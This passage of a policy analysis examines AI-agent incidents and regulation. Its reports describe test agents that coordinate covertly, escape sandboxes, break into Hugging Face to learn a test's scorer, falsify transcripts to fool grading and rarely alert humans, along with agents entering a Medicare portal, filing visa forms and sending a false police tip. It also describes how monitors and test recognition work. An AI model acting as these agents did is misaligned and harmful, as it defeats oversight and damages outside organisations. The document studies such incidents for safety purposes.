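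The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in other states. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban.

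A good average did not rule out a specific, recurring fault. The DMV could act on near misses without waiting for an injury. It restricted only the part of the service where they occurred, so Waymo's cars could keep driving on city streets. The ban's downside is hard to estimate. Some passengers will now take a car with a human driver on the freeway, and Waymo's figures for city streets do not show whether that is safer.

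### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Of the measures used for driverless cars, the recorder is the easiest to apply to AI agents. An operator can log what an agent read, which tools it used and what it changed, and an investigator can reconstruct a failure from the log. Companies already have technical reasons to keep such records, so a regulator mainly has to decide how long companies must keep them and who may see them.

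Targeted restrictions like those used for driverless cars also work for AI agents that act through tools someone controls. If an agent makes dangerous errors with payments, a regulator could order its operator to block its access to payments and leave the rest of the service running. A developer that hosts its own model can replace a faulty version for all its customers, much as Waymo updates its fleet. Neither measure works well for open-weight models.

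A general-purpose model can hardly be limited to a fixed domain the way an application can. A regulator could license an agent to schedule hospital appointments, require tests on that task, and require new tests before the agent handles prescriptions. The California DMV similarly requires an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, at least 25,000 test miles when a driverless car company wants to make certain changes to its operating conditions. This approach would not work for a general chatbot, because its users invent new uses every day. The European Union faces this problem with the technical standards for its AI Act.

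General-purpose AI has no good equivalent of the mile as a unit for measuring reliability. A mile on one city street is roughly comparable to a mile on another, whereas one "task" may be a spelling correction and the next a company's tax return. Measuring error rates for particular consequential actions would work better. A bank, for example, could compare an AI's wrong payments per million with the record of its human staff. Many other jobs have no record of human errors, so a regulator could not tell whether an AI's error rate was better or worse than the status quo.

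Discovering failures is the hardest part of driverless-car testing to copy for AI models. A crash leaves damage and usually a report, and drivers can film a car that ignores the police. A wrong answer in a private conversation may be recorded only on the developer's servers, and the user may never learn that it was wrong. Developers also replace leading models within months, so evidence about rare failures may arrive after most customers have moved to a newer model. Waymo's miles also span several software versions, but every version did the same job of driving a car.

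### When a model recognises a test

A statistical guarantee from testing depends on the system behaving the same way in use as it did in the test. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, notes that the conditions in which developers evaluate agents differ from those in safety-critical work. This is partly because realistic tests are hard to build. But Bengio and colleagues also reported that models increasingly recognise test prompts as tests, and some behave differently when they do.

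In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A language model can also learn to recognise tests, even without anyone intending it. In either case, 300,000 trials without a failure would show a regulator only how the system behaves when it recognises a trial.

The problem is less serious for factual recall. A model that has not learned a compound's boiling point cannot recall it just because it detects a test, although it may guess less readily. The problem is much more serious for tests of whether an agent stays within limits, because the agent may be able to either stay within them or break them, and the test is meant to find out which it will do. More realistic tests help, but European regulators dealt with this problem in diesel cars by also measuring emissions on the road. The counterpart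 for AI is to compare test results with a sample of what the same model does for real users, with protection for their privacy. If the two differ greatly, the test results should count for little, and the evidence would have to come from monitoring after release.

### One agent and a team of agents

Operators increasingly give a job to several agents, each with its own role. Even an honest and accurate test of one agent may not predict how such a team behaves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

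In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient on average.

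With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the same model's safety gap was only 3 points, the smallest of the five. The less capable Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of about 1 point on sepsis and at least 12 on news. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task reliably predicted how it would behave in a team on another task.

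Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, when group members leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, discover that it would miss patients, or try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. On the news task, the link was weaker and consistent for only one model.

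It is debatable whether the teams behaved badly. No program could meet both goals, and how much a hospital should spend to catch one more case is a matter of judgement. Srinivasan and colleagues assume the single agent's choice was right. The gap is still a problem for a regulator, because a test of the single agent would have suggested a far more cautious program than the one the team built.

Adding reviewers or a group chat did not reliably close the gap. The best results came from putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. All five models were Anthropic's, so other developers' models may respond differently. Nobody can test every possible team, but a regulator could require operators to test the team they intend to run, and to repeat the test when they change its model or its division of work.

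## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents separately when they found a way to work together and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, and the company did not notice for more than a week. OpenAI and a group of outside researchers later published long accounts of what went wrong, which show in unusual detail how a leading developer detects, discloses and investigates a failure of control.

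### From the first signs to the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to measure how well its models can hack, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

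The trouble began in training that spring, when agents left notes for each other in a software service that their sandboxes shared. The notes grew into a message board. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence, with times in UTC:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared service. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access. |
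| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and finds that the shared service has been taken over. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and copy credentials, private code and some data. |
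| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face recognised early that its attacker was probably an AI agent, but did not know whose it was. In its disclosure, the company described more than 17,000 automated actions and said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to KQED.

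The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside investigation, found that within hours agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

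### How long detection took

Agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI's alert came eight days and seven hours later, at 12:03 on 19 July. This was 14 days after the opening of the security incident, 22 days after the June alert and about 54 days after the internal team saw signs in late May. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI's alert and five days before OpenAI's own disclosure.

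The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems, not the break-in at Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken those credentials. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the break-in only from Hugging Face, whose investigation had already found an OpenAI address.

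OpenAI's first public statement, OpenAI (2026), said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate about the alert, but it could give readers the impression that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, said at the Black Hat security conference in August that staff had not realised the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

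Responders began to shut down the tests at 17:37 on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

Staff had noticed the message board twice before the attack. The internal team saw an agent using it in late May, and the responders on 27 June understood that agents were using the shared service to communicate and to reach other systems. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detection and response still did not know on 5 July that the board existed or what the communication meant. They treated the problem as compromised software, repaired it and let the tests resume two days later. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

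This was a failure of communication and judgement more than of technology. The monitoring tool worked in June, but nobody with the authority to stop the test concluded that they should. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to the early signs. Its shorter public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions what the internal team saw in May but omits the 27 June alert, which is arguably more damaging.

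OpenAI also did not use one of its existing monitoring methods on these tests. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, in a "chain of thought", and another AI can scan this text for signs of misconduct. The company already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding this way. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI has refined its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. An alert would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did in June.

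The new rules address that weakness by changing the default. Previously, a test could continue until someone decided to stop it. Now, after the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also defining who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, and it wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

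OpenAI also made more costly changes. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model and locked away its weights. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and extended chain-of-thought monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also training agents to stop safely when a task is broken.

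The monitoring may become less effective just as OpenAI comes to rely on it more. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in the company's tests of its next model, Astra, the chain of thought could reveal substantially less about misbehaviour than before.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after, but it was slower to give details. On 24 July, as others in the industry pressed for more, it promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI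 attack* reported. The technical report appeared 36 days after the first disclosure.

In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His criticism of the tone was fair, because the headline presented the two companies as partners addressing a security incident. But the statement also identified OpenAI's models as the attackers early in the investigation. The later report is much franker and contains most of the evidence against the company's handling of the warnings.

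A separate episode cast doubt on how complete these disclosures were. Nolan describes how OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as another message board, where they shared tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. On 28 July it had said that it knew of no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That may well be true, because writing on an open wiki is far less serious than taking over a company's servers. But the wiki's moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June, so a rule requiring companies to disclose near misses could have revealed the pattern before the Hugging Face attack. This leaves open whether European or Californian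 law already required a report.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. Its seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, concerned matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and collaboration. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how well safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. The investigators could describe the terms of their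 work, but OpenAI had the right to redact any other non-public information. It allowed them 30 direct quotations from chains of thought, whereas their private report had contained more than 100.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the investigators spent six days on site over three visits because their first drafts noted that the evidence was incomplete and OpenAI invited them back. The roughly 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) available on the first two visits contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. On the third visit, the total rose to about 1,300, which covered just over 90% of the activity on the main message board.

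Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on that board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Among those that did, some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others, and some ruined their own chances of passing the test to gather information for the group.

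Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to join. The investigators searched the transcripts for agents that had thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which had alerted anyone.

The three investigators could not read the evidence themselves in six days because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate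 deception by their analysis agents but say they cannot rule it out.

When *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was republished on the discussion site LessWrong, a reader objected that this method would fail completely if models really were conspiring with each other. That is right, although there was no quick alternative to using AI. Repeating the searches with another developer's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

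### Records that agents can alter

The investigators' most troubling discovery, made on their third visit, was that agents had falsified part of the record in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined. These transcripts showed a different command from the one the computer had run, or a result that the command had not produced. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people, and every falsification that the investigators found was a small, obvious trial. Many agents also tried to delete earlier entries, apparently without success.

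OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% unless those logs are separate from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. Neither report resolves this. The reports came out on the same day, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

An AI transcript is less trustworthy if the agent can interfere with the system that produces it, so future investigators will have to compare transcripts with records from elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues partly did this by taking 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the actions that had sent them. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. Hugging Face's own logs would be an even better check because they belong to another company.

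Such comparisons reveal missing records more reliably than skilful forgeries. The count of 96 is probably too low, because the automated search missed at least one case known to the investigators. More sophisticated tampering would be harder to find, so finding no evidence of it becomes less reassuring as agents improve. These trials were also easier to recognise because the agents wrote about them in their chains of thought, which they did not try to falsify.

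The remedy is to have a separate system write the logs and to keep a copy where the agents cannot reach it. Developers also need to secure the evidence quickly. OpenAI copied the main message board for the investigators on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete messages. The investigators think significant changes to the messages are unlikely but cannot rule them out. The repair of 6 July had already removed the earlier message board from the running system, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.

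### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that the terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the investigation to a plane-crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have days to read thousands of pages of logs. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". A 9 September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) said that OpenAI may have limited the audit, and that the agents' operation had been broader than the company had acknowledged.

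David Krueger, who researches responsible AI at the University of Montreal, sees a more lasting problem, which is that groups like METR have a reason not to press companies too hard because they need those companies to let them in again. Wijk and colleagues partly confirm this in a footnote. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

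The investigators defended the arrangement before most of this criticism was published, saying that OpenAI had brought them in voluntarily while its own inquiry was still under way. OpenAI answered their questions, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and extended their access when they asked for more data. They call this "an excellent precedent". They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Their discovery of the altered transcripts alone made the exercise worthwhile. But OpenAI was free to refuse the visit on which they made it, and a less cooperative company could have ended the work after two days.

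Air-accident investigators do not depend on such goodwill, because international aviation rules give them unrestricted access to the wreckage and the flight recorders. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records and witnesses, decides what to examine, and publishes its findings without needing the manufacturer's approval. It relies on engineers from the manufacturer and the airline, who know the aircraft best, but they do not write the conclusions. Parties to a lawsuit for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that investigators also use aviation's near-miss reports, both to review single cases and to find patterns.

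METR had called for a broader investigation than the one it was able to carry out. On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, it urged AI companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It wanted outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. In the OpenAI investigation, its researchers could not run the main model, and the terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents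 had done, but could say much less about why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

A government could close part of this gap without immediately creating an aviation-style investigation board. It could require developers to preserve records after a serious incident, let the investigator choose which period to examine and which questions to ask, and have a neutral official settle disputes over redactions. Few people outside the companies have the necessary expertise, so METR's staff might well still do the work, but they would have less reason to worry about whether developers would invite them back.

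### A loss of control or a failure of security

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that current models' abilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. The investigator is alarmed that hundreds of agents pursued a goal nobody had given them, knew they were exceeding their task and persuaded each other to continue. Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that models in earlier training runs had received rewards after probing off-limits systems, and that such probing had increased as training went on.

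Others see the incident as a more familiar kind of security failure. The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Common Dreams that very few people understand the limitations of sandboxing. Many of the sandboxes shared a single login to the service that the agents took over, the tests ran without monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere, and staff let the tests continue after an alert. Ordinary safeguards might also have made a large difference. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its public products cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

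The security reading better explains how this attack could have been prevented, because ending the tests on 27 June would have stopped it. It is less reassuring about future attacks, because OpenAI had closed the weakness it knew about by 7 July and the agents still found others that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

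The agents could be stopped. OpenAI blocked the test within about a day of the alert, and Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. But the attack had already slowed by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process ended the runs, but they do not know which one, and OpenAI's timeline records no decision to stop them.

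## Outsiders affected by AI agents: notification and liability

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, but outsiders often have no such warning. In June 2026, another OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agency learned of it from OpenAI almost three months later. Governments are only starting to decide whom a company must tell after such an event, how soon, and who pays for the damage.

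### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research question, not a hacking test. The agent had to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the company trains its models on many such questions so that they learn to find and interpret published information. This model was experimental, and OpenAI ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it took actions that OpenAI had not authorised.

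Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands, read internal files and source code, and wrote files to the server. It also retrieved statistics, some of which were not public at the time. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

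OpenAI also reported activity at three other Australian bodies that is harder to classify. The model obtained configuration data and operational logs from a public mapping tool at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Agents retrieved survey statistics from a system of Victoria's health department, and OpenAI could not tell whether outsiders were supposed to have access to them. Agents also tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare, and the material they downloaded there appears to have been public. An agent that downloads what a website makes available to anyone may not have crossed a limit, but the website's owner would still want to know about it.

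### How OpenAI told the government

OpenAI found the breach because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review billions of earlier training and test runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had used it. Anyone else who found the weakness during that time might have used it too.

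OpenAI emailed a public inbox to report a flaw that its own model had exploited. That would be a reasonable step for a stranger, but OpenAI could have asked to speak to someone senior. The government was also slow, and the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), criticised both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure. It also found that the government's own procedures were designed for malicious attacks and did not help staff recognise a new kind of incident.

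The email was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but in its public statement at the end of September, it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. The company may have discovered this after sending the email. Still, a duty to notify should include a duty to correct the first notice, since an agency that believes its passwords are safe has less reason to change them.

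Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September. The next day, Hashim (2026) argued in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* that the late notification was more troubling than the break-in. This seems right, since the agent took little of value. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

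### Visa forms, a police tip and three companies' websites

Agents from two other developers also affected outsiders during tests in 2026. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reported that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after the practice environments they were supposed to use failed to load. They filed one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the department had not processed any of them when the mistake was discovered.

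On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected webpages. Filling in a form on a police website was close to what the model had been told to do, so the fault lies at least as much with the design of the test as with the model. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, but the police pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

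Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies in May while an outside security firm, Irregular, was testing it. The test was apparently misconfigured, and the model reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google says the model treated the sites as part of the exercise and stopped each time.

Three intervals matter for the people affected: how long the company took to detect the event, how long it then took to tell them, and how much later the public found out.

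| Episode | Event to detection | Detection to telling those affected | Telling those affected to telling the public | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 days | 97 days |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 4–5 months for the first, 6–10 weeks for the rest |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | Over 2 months | Under 3 weeks | Under 3 weeks | 83 days |
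| Company websites (Google) | Probably 2–3 months | Unclear | Unclear | About 4 months |

The Google estimate is an inference. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to disclose the intrusions, which became public on 18 September. If they are counting from the day Google found out, it found out in late July.

Detection was the longest stage in the two episodes with the clearest dates. This limits what a reporting deadline can do, because the deadline normally starts when the company discovers the event. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within three days of 12 August, the agency would have known 26 days earlier, but still 57 days after the break-in. Such a deadline can also give a company a reason not to look. It works better if companies must also check, within a fixed time, what agents with internet access have done.

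A delay before telling the public is easier to defend, because announcing a weakness before its owner has repaired it invites others to exploit it. Fourteen days is not an unreasonable time for repairs. The risk is that the company and the affected organisation may both prefer silence. In the Medicare case, the Prime Minister told the public, and government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

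### When a company should have to notify

Google stayed silent because it saw the incident as a case of "mistaken identity", not misalignment, and thought the model had "acted appropriately" by stopping, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google may well be right about the model, since an agent that stops when it discovers its mistake is safer than one that carries on, and letting it onto real websites during a test is mainly a human error.

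But the three companies needed to know that someone had got into their websites, whatever the explanation. The duty to notify should depend on what happened to the outsider. A company would have to notify anyone whose systems its agent had entered without permission, and anyone to whom the agent had sent a false report or application. If the duty depended on misalignment instead, the developer would have to diagnose its model before it warned anyone, and the developer has the most to lose from that diagnosis.

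Australia's proposals partly address this. On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with a time limit, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". That wording could cover the Gemini intrusions whether or not the model was misaligned. It is less clear whether it would cover the Philadelphia tip, because that was not a cyber incident and the model was arguably following instructions. The government has not yet said how long the time limit would be.

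It also plans an AI safety regulator. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), ministers are considering obligations for AI companies to

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment,
- identify and manage serious risks from their models,
- notify the government rapidly of incidents,
- allow independent evaluation of their models,
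- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, and
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

The first of these is important because the model that broke into the Medicare portal was never on sale, so a law that covered only released products would have missed it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that officials expect the AI Safety Institute to assess models independently. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where people able to do this would come from. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not set out the penalties.

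The standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Control over market access gives Australia some power over companies based abroad, but less over a developer with no Australian customers, even though that developer's agents can reach Australian websites just as easily.

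Another recommendation is to explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. Australia already has "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how authorities may use information that a company gives them about a cyber incident. Such protection encourages candour, as it does with American air-accident reports, but a government that also wants to punish companies must keep it narrow. It could bar prosecutors from using the report itself but let them prove the same facts from the company's logs.

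### Minimum standards for testers

Testing often involves a second company, as it did with Gemini, which makes it less clear who should warn the outsiders. In another case, agents that Trajectory Labs was testing probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. In response, Epoch proposed that testers should, at a minimum, get consent before a test, monitor it and report fully afterwards.

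Companies that hire people to attack their systems normally give them written permission first. Requiring the same consent for tests of AI agents would rule out deliberately testing an agent's hacking skills on a stranger's website. It would not have prevented most of the other episodes, since nobody had chosen Services Australia or the three companies as targets. Testers also cannot ask every website for permission before an agent reads a public page. A more practical rule for research tasks would let agents read public pages but not log in, submit forms or change anything on a site unless its owner has agreed. The tester can enforce much of this with software outside the agent's control, or give the agent copies of websites to work on.

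Monitoring addresses the longest interval. The visa forms and the police tip were single actions that left the test environment, so a tester could have held each one until a person or another program approved it. This would slow the test down, but few tests need to take actions like these. It is harder to catch an agent that appears to be reading a website normally and gradually goes further, as in the Medicare case.

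Full reporting requires the tester and the developer to agree on who reports. The tester may hold the logs, while the developer knows the model and may have seen the same behaviour elsewhere. If each can wait for the other, the outsider may never be told. A rule could make both responsible until one of them has notified the affected organisation, and also require the tester to send its findings to the developer. Irregular was also involved in similar incidents with models from OpenAI and Meta, according to Bot Mutiny, so a tester may recognise a pattern that no single developer can see.

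These are still proposals by an affected organisation, and a tester that ignores them faces no penalty. A developer could make them binding in its contracts with testers, or a government could require them of any company that gives an unreleased model internet access.

### Criminal law and the problem of intent

Companies have mostly not been held legally responsible for what their agents did. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded their authorised access. Even its provision on recklessly caused damage requires intentional access. Because an AI model is not a legal person, prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company intended the break-in, and nobody at OpenAI had asked the agent to enter the Medicare portal.

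In each of these episodes, it is known whose model it was and which company was running the test, so Fischer and Presta go too far in concluding that no clear responsible party can be identified when AI systems act by themselves. Prosecutors still lack evidence of a guilty state of mind, but a legislature can decide that a different kind of fault is enough.

Australia is considering such a change. It is not clear whether the Medicare breach broke any Australian law, and Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason. The review recommended that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose staff or agents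 bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors would no longer have to find out what anyone intended, and the trial would be about the company's precautions.

The proposed wording has two problems. "Harmful conduct" may not cover an intrusion whose direct effects Albanese himself called minor. The offence also targets the developer, even though the mistake may be someone else's. If it had applied to the Gemini test, Google could have been prosecuted for a misconfigured exercise that Irregular was running, although a court might have accepted that hiring a specialist firm was a reasonable step. Extending the offence to operators would solve the second problem.

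The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough. Personal liability would get executives' attention, but it would also give staff a strong reason to keep quiet about near misses. It therefore fits best where someone has concealed an incident or ignored a clear warning. The review's other suggestion, criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", is closer to targeting those cases.

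### Negligence and the Hugging Face lawsuit

Someone harmed by another's carelessness can sue for negligence without proving intent. In common-law countries such as the United States and Australia, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of damage the law compensates.

A developer now has a weak defence in claiming that nobody could foresee a research agent breaking into a government website. That defence was already doubtful in June, because an internal team at OpenAI had noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May, about three weeks before the Medicare breach, although in a different test.

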